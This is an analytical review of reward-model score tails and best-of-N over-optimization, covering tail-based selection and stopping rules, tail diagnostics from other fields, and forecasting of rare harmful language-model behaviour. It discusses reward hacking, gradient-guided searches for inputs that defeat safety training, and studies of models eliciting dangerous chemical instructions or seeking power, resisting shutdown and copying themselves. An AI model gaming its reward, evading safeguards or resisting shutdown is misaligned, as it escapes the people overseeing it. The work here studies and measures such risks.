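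Pythia's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for the generated texts, where the exponential plot bent downwards. The result for Starling on random tokens was unclear. The scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier on the exponential plot and the Hill estimate of about 0.20 mentioned earlier. But a language model hardly ever writes random tokens, so the generated texts are better evidence.

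Random samples rarely contain the most extreme inputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them by repeatedly replacing tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. This is a fast version of a method for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The best input they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1340).

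A policy that produced this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35. Its average score would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.019. (The paper gives 0.026, which does not match its own inputs.) A policy that always chose from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses would have the same KL divergence and raise the score far more. The search therefore found nothing like the exploits that the theorem on heavy tails allows, which raise the score a lot with little KL divergence. But the search ignored how probable each input was, and an exploit written in fluent English might score lower yet raise the average much more for the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues say that they can't rule out heavier tails among the more than 10^2000 possible inputs.

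Zhou summarizes this work as showing that current reward models are light-tailed in practice. Results from two small, older models can't support such a general claim. Even for Starling, a sample of 16,000 texts would more likely than not miss a response type rarer than about one in 23,000.

Later studies examined many responses to the same prompt, which is the distribution that matters for best-of-N. Faria and Smith, who found that scores resembled a mixture of two normal distributions, also worked out how the highest score should then behave. For large N it approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for maxima when ξ = 0. With a single normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its most likely value is

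μ + σ[√(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π)/(2√(2 log N))],

and its scale is σ/√(2 log N). At N = 1,000, the most likely maximum is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, with a scale of about 0.27. For a mixture, the formula uses the component with the larger variance, with N reduced to that component's share of the draws.

The Gumbel formula matched simulated maxima well from N = 32 upwards, but the simulation drew its scores from a normal distribution. The match therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether the formula fits reward-model scores. To test that, researchers would need to divide a large set of scores from a reward model into groups of N and compare the groups' maxima with the formula.

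Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined the upper tails of real reward-model scores. They took two unfinished solutions to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. Normal curves fitted only to the top 20% of each set of scores matched those scores with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. The fit looked similar for nine more unfinished solutions.

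These R² values are weaker evidence than they appear, because a quantile plot compares two sorted lists, which rise together even when the fit is poor. A normal curve fitted to all the scores reached 0.985 and 0.971 even though it visibly failed at the extremes. Also, only five of the 5,000 scores lie above the 99.9th percentile.

Li and colleagues also used the normal tail to choose which unfinished solution to continue. They estimated the tail's mean and standard deviation from a few completions of each one and predicted the highest score that many more would reach. They then used the remaining budget on the most promising one. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the highest scores added up to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for ordinary best-of-N with the same budget of 1,000. This suggests the extrapolation is useful for predicting scores, but it doesn't show that the answers were better, because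 Li and colleagues measured success by the reward model's own scores, although the problems have checkable answers.

| Study | Reward model | Scores examined | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Roughly normal |
| Kwa and colleagues | Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal, otherwise unclear |
| Kwa and colleagues | Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 generated texts | Roughly normal |
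| Faria and Smith | Tülu 3 8B | 1,024 responses to each of nine prompts | Mixture of two normals |
| Li and colleagues | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions | Normal in the top 20% |

None of these studies found a clear power law in a reward model's scores for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues still consider heavy-tailed rewards a serious possibility, but they had to create heavy tails artificially for their own experiments.

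### Why do light-tailed scores and over-optimization occur together?

Faria and Smith provide the best single example because they also tested best-of-N with the Tülu 3 reward model. As N grew, its error rate across five benchmarks fell and then rose. At 1,024 responses per question, its average score was 53.5%. Choosing the most common answer, or for open-ended tasks the response most similar to the others, scored 62.3% on average without the reward model. The gap was wider on a set of competition mathematics problems, at 31.6% against 49.4%. Yet the reward model's scores looked like two normal distributions.

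Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines Gao and colleagues saw happened because error and utility depend on each other. Features that give a response an unusually large error, such as padding or false confidence, may also make the response worse. Yano and colleagues measured larger variance among incorrect responses, which is consistent with this explanation.

Kwa and colleagues also mention two rival explanations. One is that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors that open models lack. The nearly straight proxy curves make this unlikely, since scores with a power-law tail would have made the curves bend sharply upwards.

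Or the open models may have heavy tails that a better search would find. Such tails can't explain much over-optimization under best-of-N. By the earlier bound on rare defects, a substantial decline by N = 1,000 has to come from responses that make up at least roughly one in several thousand, and samples of 5,000 or 16,000 would usually include a few of them. Undetected heavy tails could still explain over-optimization in reinforcement learning, because training can make a response common even if the starting policy would write it once in a billion attempts.

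Utility can also fall temporarily when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, because the guarantee for such errors covers only the limit of very strong optimization. Suppose utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and errors are normal with standard deviation 1 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%, regardless of utility. The probability that a response has utility 1 is 87% at a score of 3 but 63% at a score of 5, which about one response in 290 exceeds. It recovers to 74% at a score of 10 and 90% at 20, but only about one response in 23,000 scores above 10. An experiment that stopped at N = 1,000 would therefore show the decline but not the recovery.

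Studies with a gold model could distinguish between these explanations, because they have both scores for every response. After putting the two scores on a common scale, a researcher could subtract one from the other to get the error, plot its tail, and check whether the spread of the error changes with the gold score. Gao and colleagues did not report such a plot. Aouad and colleagues had more than a million test responses, which is enough to look for errors as rare as one in 100,000, although only about ten responses would have errors that extreme.

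## Do tail-based rules improve best-of-N selection?

Three methods from 2026 apply ideas about tails to best-of-N selection. Two need only scores, and the third needs labels. HedgeTune, a 2025 method that tunes selection directly on labels, is a useful comparison.

| Method | What it measures | Needs labels | Estimates tail shape | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Tails | Gaps between the top scores and the maximum | No | Yes | How strongly selection favours high scores |
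| Tail-tension stopping | Means and spreads of two groups of scores | No | No | When sampling stops |
| Tail calibration | Average utility of the top-ranked responses | Yes | No | The largest N allowed |
| HedgeTune | Utility across the score quantiles | Yes | No | N, or another selection setting |

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues published in March 2026, is the only one of the four that estimates a tail index. For each prompt, it takes these steps:

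1. Draw N responses and divide their scores by the highest possible score, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the Hill formula to the gaps below 1, using the top √N scores. The result, κ̂, is an estimate of −ξ.
3. Compute α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a pivot shared by all prompts.
4. Give each response with score r the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ is a temperature, and choose one response at random in proportion to the weights.

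As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the highest scores. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which rises only linearly with the score. A prompt with many responses near the maximum has a large κ̂, so it gets the more cautious selection.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection. Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored them, giving 36 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. Four more combinations used AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, with a separate reward model in place of true utility. For each prompt, the researchers resampled sets of 1 to 1,024 responses from a pool of at least 4,096.

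Best-of-N and the exponential rule typically improved at first and then got worse as N grew. The linear rule avoided the decline but levelled off early. Best-of-Tails usually reached higher utility than the linear rule without a later fall. It beat every fixed rule in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with the Gemma reward model on MATH, but only matched best-of-N or the linear rule in others. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no table of accuracies, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

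### Does the gain come from the tail estimate?

A rule that is moderately cautious with every prompt might do as well as one that adapts to each prompt's tail. The published ablations don't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of moderate caution. They vary only λ and κ₀, one at a time, with one language model and one reward model on GSM8K at N = 1,024. A very large κ₀ reproduces the exponential rule and a very small one the linear rule. Intermediate values did better than both.

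But changing κ₀ changes the average amount of caution as well as the differences between prompts. Hsu and colleagues don't report results from giving every prompt the same intermediate α, or from swapping the estimates between prompts at random. Either change would test the tail estimates directly, because unchanged accuracy would mean they contribute nothing.

The formula gives some reason to suspect that much of the benefit comes from general caution. The table compares the weights of two responses at λ = 0.01, the temperature used in the ablation of κ₀.

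| α | κ̂ that produces it | Weight of a score of 0.9 relative to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | 22,026 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 × κ₀ | 223 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 × κ₀ | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | κ₀ | 1.26 |
| Approaching 2 | Far above κ₀ | 1.12 |

Almost all the change happens close to α = 1. In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median of κ̂ across prompts, so half the prompts have an α of at least 1.5 and get nearly linear weights. Only prompts with a κ̂ far below the median get strong selection.

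Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this limit. At α = 1.5, a response with twice the score of another is at most four times as likely to be selected, however small λ is. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the rule then selects no more strongly than best-of-3, even from 1,024 responses. On AlpacaFarm, κ₀ was 0.1. Under the paper's model of the tail, a prompt with κ = 0.1 gets a response whose score quantile averages at most 6/7, the same as under best-of-6. Prompts with smaller κ̂ get stronger selection, so the average over all prompts could be higher. Still, for a typical prompt the published formula behaves much like best-of-N with a very small N, which would prevent most over-optimization without information about tails.

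Setting κ₀ to the median also means the rule can't give an absolute warning. It always classifies half the prompts as heavier-tailed, whether the reward model is reliable on all of them or on none.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses. At N = 50, it uses seven scores. If the true κ equals κ₀, α falls between 1.29 and 1.65 for 95% of prompts, compared with 1.41 to 1.58 at N = 1,024. At λ = 0.01, the relative weight in the table varies only from about 1.5 to 1.2 even across the wider range. Noise does little harm there because the choice of response barely depends on the estimate. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a score distribution with several peaks can distort the estimate, which matters because Faria and Smith found two-part mixtures in all three reward models they examined.

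### Stopping before incorrect responses win

Tail-tension stopping, which Yano and colleagues proposed in October 2026, fits two normal distributions to a problem's scores and stops sampling at the estimated crossover, n*. It waits for at least 32 responses, and stops early only if the distribution with the lower mean, which it treats as the incorrect responses, has the larger spread. It then returns the highest-scoring response so far. The rule assumes normal tails, for which the tail index ξ is zero, and does not estimate ξ.

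The data came from an existing collection of language models' answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of one problem and one model. The table gives average measured score distributions for a few combinations, along with the crossover calculated from those averages using the formula. Individual problems can differ widely from the averages.

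| Reward model | Answers | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect | Implied n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 22 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.48 | 2.74 | 125 |
| Skywork Llama-8B | Llama 3 8B on MATH | 18 | 11 | 7.3 | 8.6 | About 1 million |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B on MATH | 17 | 11 | 5.9 | 4.7 | None |

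The first three rows all meet the condition for eventual over-optimization, but only the first two imply over-optimization at a budget people are likely to use. Of the individual cases, 71% met the condition, yet average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for all four reward models with tabulated results. An alarm based on the condition alone would go off for most problems, so it must rely mainly on the estimate of n*.

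The next table compares plain best-of-N with the stopping rule at a maximum of 8,192 responses. "Declining problems" are those that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, a classification that requires labels.

| Reward model | All problems, plain | All problems, with stopping | Declining problems, plain | Declining problems, with stopping | Declining problems at N = 32 | Responses saved |
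|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 25.2% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 32% |

On the declining problems, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost after N = 32. It therefore detects some of the decline, but on many of these problems it stops too late or not at all. Capping every problem at 32 would protect the declining ones better, but would lower overall accuracy by about five percentage points with three of the four reward models and three points with the other.

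The stopping rule also saves computation, so a fair comparison should give plain best-of-N the same average number of responses. Interpolating between the reported budgets gives the rule an advantage of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points at a maximum of 8,192 responses, and of −0.1 to 0.1 points at a maximum of 1,024. An operator with an ordinary budget would do about as well without the rule, by drawing fewer responses for every problem.

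Yano and colleagues also compared tail-tension stopping with five versions of an earlier optimal-stopping rule. At an average of 64 responses, the best of those versions scored 32.3% and tail-tension stopping scored 32.2%. At an average of 1,024, the scores were 32.2% and 33.9%. Tail-tension stopping kept improving with more responses, while the earlier rules slowly got worse.

### When the two groups are the wrong way round

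In the 11% of cases where correct responses have the lower average score, the stopping rule confuses the two groups, with one of two results:

- In 1.4% of all cases, correct responses have the lower mean but the larger spread. Accuracy should fall and later recover, and the rule may stop before the recovery.
- In the other 9.7%, incorrect responses have the higher mean and at least as large a spread. Accuracy falls from the start, but the rule sees nothing wrong and keeps sampling.

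Yano and colleagues suggest acting only when the two means differ by at least 1. This would cut the share of cases at risk of a harmful stop to 0.4%, but the share in which stopping could help would also fall, from 71% to 57%. It would not help with the 9.7% of cases in which the rule never stops. The cutoff's effect also depends on each reward model's units. A gap of 1 is most of the distance between the groups for RAMO on GSM8K, but a seventh of it for Skywork Llama-8B on MATH.

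These percentages describe the true groups of correct and incorrect responses, which the fitted components may not match. Normal distributions also often fit the scores poorly. When Skywork Qwen3-8B scored Pythia-12B's incorrect answers on MATH, a normal distribution passed an Anderson–Darling test only 9% of the time, while a skewed version passed 41%.

### Checking the top of the ranking with labels

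Also in October 2026, Gui and colleagues measured utility directly. Their audit starts from the tail excess defined earlier. If it is negative, the auditor caps N at the value that gave the highest utility in the labelled data.

A first check of the underlying theory used 162 simulated settings, with three distributions of utility and nine kinds of error. In the 54 settings with uniform utility, some of them described earlier, best-of-N clearly declined in 24, was still improving at N = 512 in 20, and levelled off or gave unclear results in 10. Higher correlation delayed the decline. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss by N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility.

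Twelve more settings used normal errors whose spread depended on utility. In the six where good responses had the noisiest scores, utility was always highest at N = 512. Utility declined in four of the six where bad responses had the noisiest scores. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations. Since the best possible response was only 1.73 above average, selection in that setting ended up worse than a random choice, even though the errors were not heavy-tailed.

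A test on real reward models varied only the models' input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The reward models then scored the same answers with the question, without it, with a placeholder in its place, or with a question from another problem. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B.

| What the reward model read | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
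|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point |

Only the answer-only row had a loss too large to be explained by chance, and it was also the only row with a negative tail excess. The missing question can't be the whole explanation, because the placeholder version also removed the question and the decline disappeared. The answer-only version put the answer in place of the user's message, and Gui and colleagues consider this format change an important alternative explanation.

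The best N was 3 or 4, which also implies that utility started to fall near the 75th percentile of scores. A tail fit to only the scores above the 95th percentile would have started far above that point.

### Failures in code

The largest test used public data in which four language models had answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming, with 32 responses per prompt. Thirteen reward models and five tasks gave 65 task–model pairs. The audit compared the top four responses to each prompt with the average of all 32. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

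| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

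Four of the six made results worse from N = 2 onward, and they ranked correct programs above incorrect ones less than half the time. Their ranking was poor in general, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Only Eurus-7B met the strict statistical test for a rise followed by a fall, and its rise ended at N = 2. The public data therefore contain no clear case of the most worrying failure, in which a reward model ranks most responses well but the highest-scoring ones badly. With 32 responses per prompt, the data were unlikely to reveal a rare failure of this kind.

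Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model whose scores for ordinary text looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues. They did not examine its scores for code, so the two results don't conflict. But a light score tail on one kind of text evidently didn't guarantee that the model would perform well on another.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and were more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. These correlations don't establish which features the reward models rewarded.

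### Which measures predict where a cap helps?

Gui and colleagues tested the audit on fresh data by splitting the prompts for each pair into two halves. They chose a cap on one half, measured the benefit on the other, and then swapped the halves. Nine of the 130 tests showed a clear benefit, eight in programming and one in science.

They then tested which measurements on the first half predicted those nine, and compared the predictors by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test where the cap helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one where it didn't.

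| Predictor | Needs labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Pairing each of the nine positive tests with each of the 121 negative tests gives 1,089 pairs. The tail excess ordered about 1,070 of them correctly, and rank accuracy ordered about 1,059 correctly. The near tie makes sense because the failing reward models were poor throughout the ranking. The tail excess might do better where a defect affects only the top of the ranking, as in some of the simulations, but this data set had too few such cases to tell.

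The spread of the top scores did no better than chance, since its interval includes 0.5. But spread is not a tail index, and the comparison did not estimate ξ. 32 responses would have been too few for a good estimate, since the top 5% contains only one or two scores. Gui and colleagues also could not run Best-of-Tails, because the public scores had no known maximum. A direct comparison of a tail index with a labelled audit on the same responses is still missing.

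The experiment offers some evidence that cautious selection tuned on labels works as well as the cap, which acts only when the top of the ranking looks bad. As an alternative to the cap, the researchers used a soft rule that gives higher-ranked responses a better chance of selection, and they set its strength on the labelled half of the data. On the six failing pairs, the cap and the soft rule each raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 pairs, the cap gained 0.9 points and the soft rule 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

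### Tuning selection directly

HedgeTune uses labels without looking for a tail defect first. Khalaf and colleagues designed it to find the best setting for a selection method from paired proxy scores and true utilities. It converts the scores to quantiles and searches for the setting at which average utility stops rising. For best-of-N, if we treat N as continuous, this happens when

the average of Q(u) × (1/N + log u) = 0,

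where Q(u) is the calibration curve and the average is over the winner's quantile u. In the earlier example of the reward model for programs, the solution is N ≈ 13.6, which agrees with the best whole number, 14. The same approach can set the strength of a softer rule or the average number of candidates in Best-of-Poisson. In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues found that tuned selection significantly outperformed standard best-of-N with little extra computation.

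The labels for HedgeTune or a tail-excess audit have to be for outputs from the language model in use. Gui and colleagues found that Eurus-7B's tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five failing reward models also changed sign from one language model to another. A cap chosen for one language model could therefore be useless or harmful for another, even if the task and the reward model stay the same.

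## Where have tail-shape diagnostics served as warnings elsewhere, and when have they misled?

Statisticians, network engineers and safety researchers already use fitted tails as automatic warnings. In several cases, researchers could check the warning against a known answer, which helps show what a tail-shape warning for reward models would need.

### Warning that an average is unreliable

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution, the target p, from draws of another, the proposal g, that is easier to sample. Each draw gets a weight r = p/g, which corrects for how often g produces it compared with p. To estimate the average of a quantity h, the analyst computes

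(sum of r × h) / (sum of r).

If the proposal rarely produces values that are common under the target, those values get very large weights. A few draws then determine the average, and the estimate jumps whenever another such value appears.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, detect this problem using k̂, an estimate of the weights' tail index. With S draws, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 3√S weights, or to the largest fifth if that is fewer. They replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution so that no single draw has too much influence. The software warns if k̂ is above 0.7, or above a lower cutoff when S is small.

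The tail index k determines how quickly a weighted average converges as the sample size S grows. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the error shrinks like 1/√S. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the weights still have a finite mean, but the error shrinks only like S^(k−1). Vehtari and colleagues derive a rough minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)).

If the target is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the proposal is one with mean 1/θ, the weights have a tail index of exactly 1 − 1/θ.

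| θ | Tail index of the weights | Minimum number of draws | Increase in draws needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 32 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | About 5 times |
| 3.3 | 0.7 | About 2,000 | 10 times |
| 5 | 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 billion | About 1,000 times |

Solving the same formula for k gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/log₁₀ S for a sample of S draws. The cutoff is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,000. Vehtari and colleagues keep it at 0.7 for larger samples because, when k is above 0.7, most of the error is bias, which the usual standard error doesn't measure. In simulations with exact power-law weights, the number of draws needed to reach a fixed error closely matched the formula.

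A harder test used a normal target distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions and a Student-t proposal with seven degrees of freedom. The weights had a negative true tail index and an upper limit, so standard theory implies that the error will eventually shrink at the usual rate. But with 10,000 draws, k̂ rose past 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero, and by 512, halving the error would have taken about 16 times as many draws. In 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit was about 2 × 10^77, far beyond any weight in the sample. k̂ was wrong as an estimate of the limiting tail, but it correctly showed that the average was unreliable at that sample size.

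The estimate can also change as the sample grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) compared three pairs of target and proposal distributions. With 100 draws, k̂ was nearly the same for all three (0.66, 0.66 and 0.64), but with much larger samples it was 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28.

Noise is less of a problem than it would be for a reward-model alarm. With 4,000 draws, the method fits 189 weights, and the standard-error formula gives about 0.12 for a true index of 0.7. But reliability declines gradually around the cutoff, and after a false alarm the user only needs more draws or a better proposal. A missed warning is more serious. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy tail can look light in a small sample and cite an artificial example, but they report seeing this in their own simulations and applications only with very small samples.

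*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the method to sequential Monte Carlo, which moves weighted samples through a series of distributions.

### Setting an alarm level for a stream of data

An operator who monitors a stream of measurements needs to know how high a value must be to justify an alarm. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, set this level with an algorithm called SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold). The operator chooses only q, the acceptable chance that a normal value triggers the alarm. SPOT then works as follows:

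1. Collect about 1,000 values and set a threshold u at their 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 exceedances.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances by maximum likelihood and calculate the alarm level z.
3. If a new value is above z, raise an alarm and leave the value out of the model. If it is between u and z, add it to the exceedances and update the fit. If it is below u, only count it.

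With m exceedances among n values, the alarm level is

z = u + (σ/ξ) × [(qn/m)^(−ξ) − 1].

SPOT's alarm level is much less sensitive to errors in ξ than an alarm on ξ itself would be. For standard normal data with q = 0.001, the correct level is 3.09. With 20 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. If σ is chosen to match the average exceedance, an estimate of ξ = −0.2 gives a level of 3.05, and ξ = 0.2 gives 3.26. These estimates imply very different limiting tails, but the alarm levels differ by only 7% because SPOT extrapolates only from the top 2% of values to the top 0.1%.

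Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on internet traffic in which another system had labelled the attacks. They tracked the share of packets requesting a new connection, which rises when an attacker scans a network. After calibrating SPOT on 1,000 windows of 50 milliseconds from one day, they ran it on the next day's traffic. Flagging all the traffic in windows that triggered an alarm caught 86% of the malicious flows, with a false positive rate below 4%. This result doesn't show whether q was accurate, because q applies to windows and the false positive rate was measured over flows.

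SPOT assumes that the distribution of normal values stays the same. A variant, DSPOT, handles drift by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values before applying the same steps. This corrects for changes in level but not in spread. If the standard deviation of Gaussian data doubled, the share of values above the old 0.1% alarm level would rise to about 6%.

DSPOT also keeps old exceedances when it fits the tail. When Siffer and colleagues ran it on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, large upward peaks became rarer partway through, but the alarm level stayed high. They suggest keeping only the most recent exceedances, which would make the algorithm adapt faster but leave fewer data for each fit.

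Later work confirms that drift is a weakness. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) says DSPOT only slightly relaxes the assumption of a stable distribution. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) warns that time-varying alarm levels can follow noise and detect fewer anomalies.

Researchers often add information that SPOT was designed not to need. *DeepHYDRA* (2024), which describes a fault detector for computer systems, calibrates SPOT on data known to contain no anomalies. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's alarm level by an extra factor, so q alone no longer sets the level.

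### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may behave safely in 1,000 test conversations and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from small tests. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model shows a particular unwanted behaviour in its response. Even a query the model nearly always refuses has some small p, so a test with no failures can still contain information about risk.

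They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume the scores have an exponential upper tail. This fixes the tail index at zero, so they don't have to estimate it. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is two thirds here. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the probability for the one-in-1,000 query were about three times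 higher, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise to 6.4%.

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

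| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are measured in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. Underestimating risk is usually the more harmful mistake for a safety warning, and the tail method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

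Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions about a model's role could lead it to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05 on individual multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The two methods performed about equally well on averages over random sets of questions.

All these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their queries in response to the model, as determined attackers would. They suggest continuously updating the forecasts while the model is in use, to account for changes in the queries.

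### A robustness score that can fail silently

An *adversarial example* is an input, often an image, with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers can search for such changes with attack algorithms, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates how large a change must be before it can alter the answer.

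The score depends on how fast the classifier's output can change near an image. Suppose the chosen answer leads another by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change to the image. Then no change smaller than 0.5 can put the other answer ahead. This maximum rate is called the *local Lipschitz constant*, and computing it exactly is impractical for large networks.

CLEVER estimates the steepest slope around the image by sampling 500 batches of 1,024 random points and recording the largest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end (the Weibull domain) to those 500 maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate.

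The distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly every image, but the CLEVER scores were less reliable. A score is wrong if an attack succeeds with a smaller change than the score. This happened for up to 4% of images on two large classifiers and up to 25% on a third, depending on the attack and the target answer. In one test of a digit classifier with a defence that caps its internal signals, the average score was 3.31, but attacks needed an average change of only 2.35.

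*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how the score could fail completely. Suppose a network first rounds its inputs, so its output changes only in steps. The slope is zero within each step, and random points almost never land on an edge between steps. CLEVER therefore treats the output as constant, even if crossing one edge would change the answer. This is *gradient masking*, in which a network's slopes give no useful information about its weaknesses.

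CLEVER's theory excludes true staircases, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very narrow ramp. If the ramps cover one ten-millionth of a single input's range, all 512,000 sampled slopes are zero about 95% of the time. Fitting a distribution to those zeros can't reveal the ramps. Goodfellow called such errors silent failures because the user sees a good score and no warning.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works and can therefore round the input as usual but ignore the rounding when calculating slopes. They tested this on 100 images with a 121-layer classifier. When the target was the second most likely answer, the average score was 0.142 for unaltered images, 0.102 for images with fewer colour levels and 0.115 for compressed images, so neither transformation made the network look more robust.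 They also rejected Goodfellow's claim that limited numerical precision would cause similar failures, because CLEVER calculates slopes directly instead of comparing outputs at nearby points.

The reply solves the problem when the designer knows where the masking occurs. Goodfellow had already allowed for that possibility, and his objection about unnoticed masking remains unanswered.

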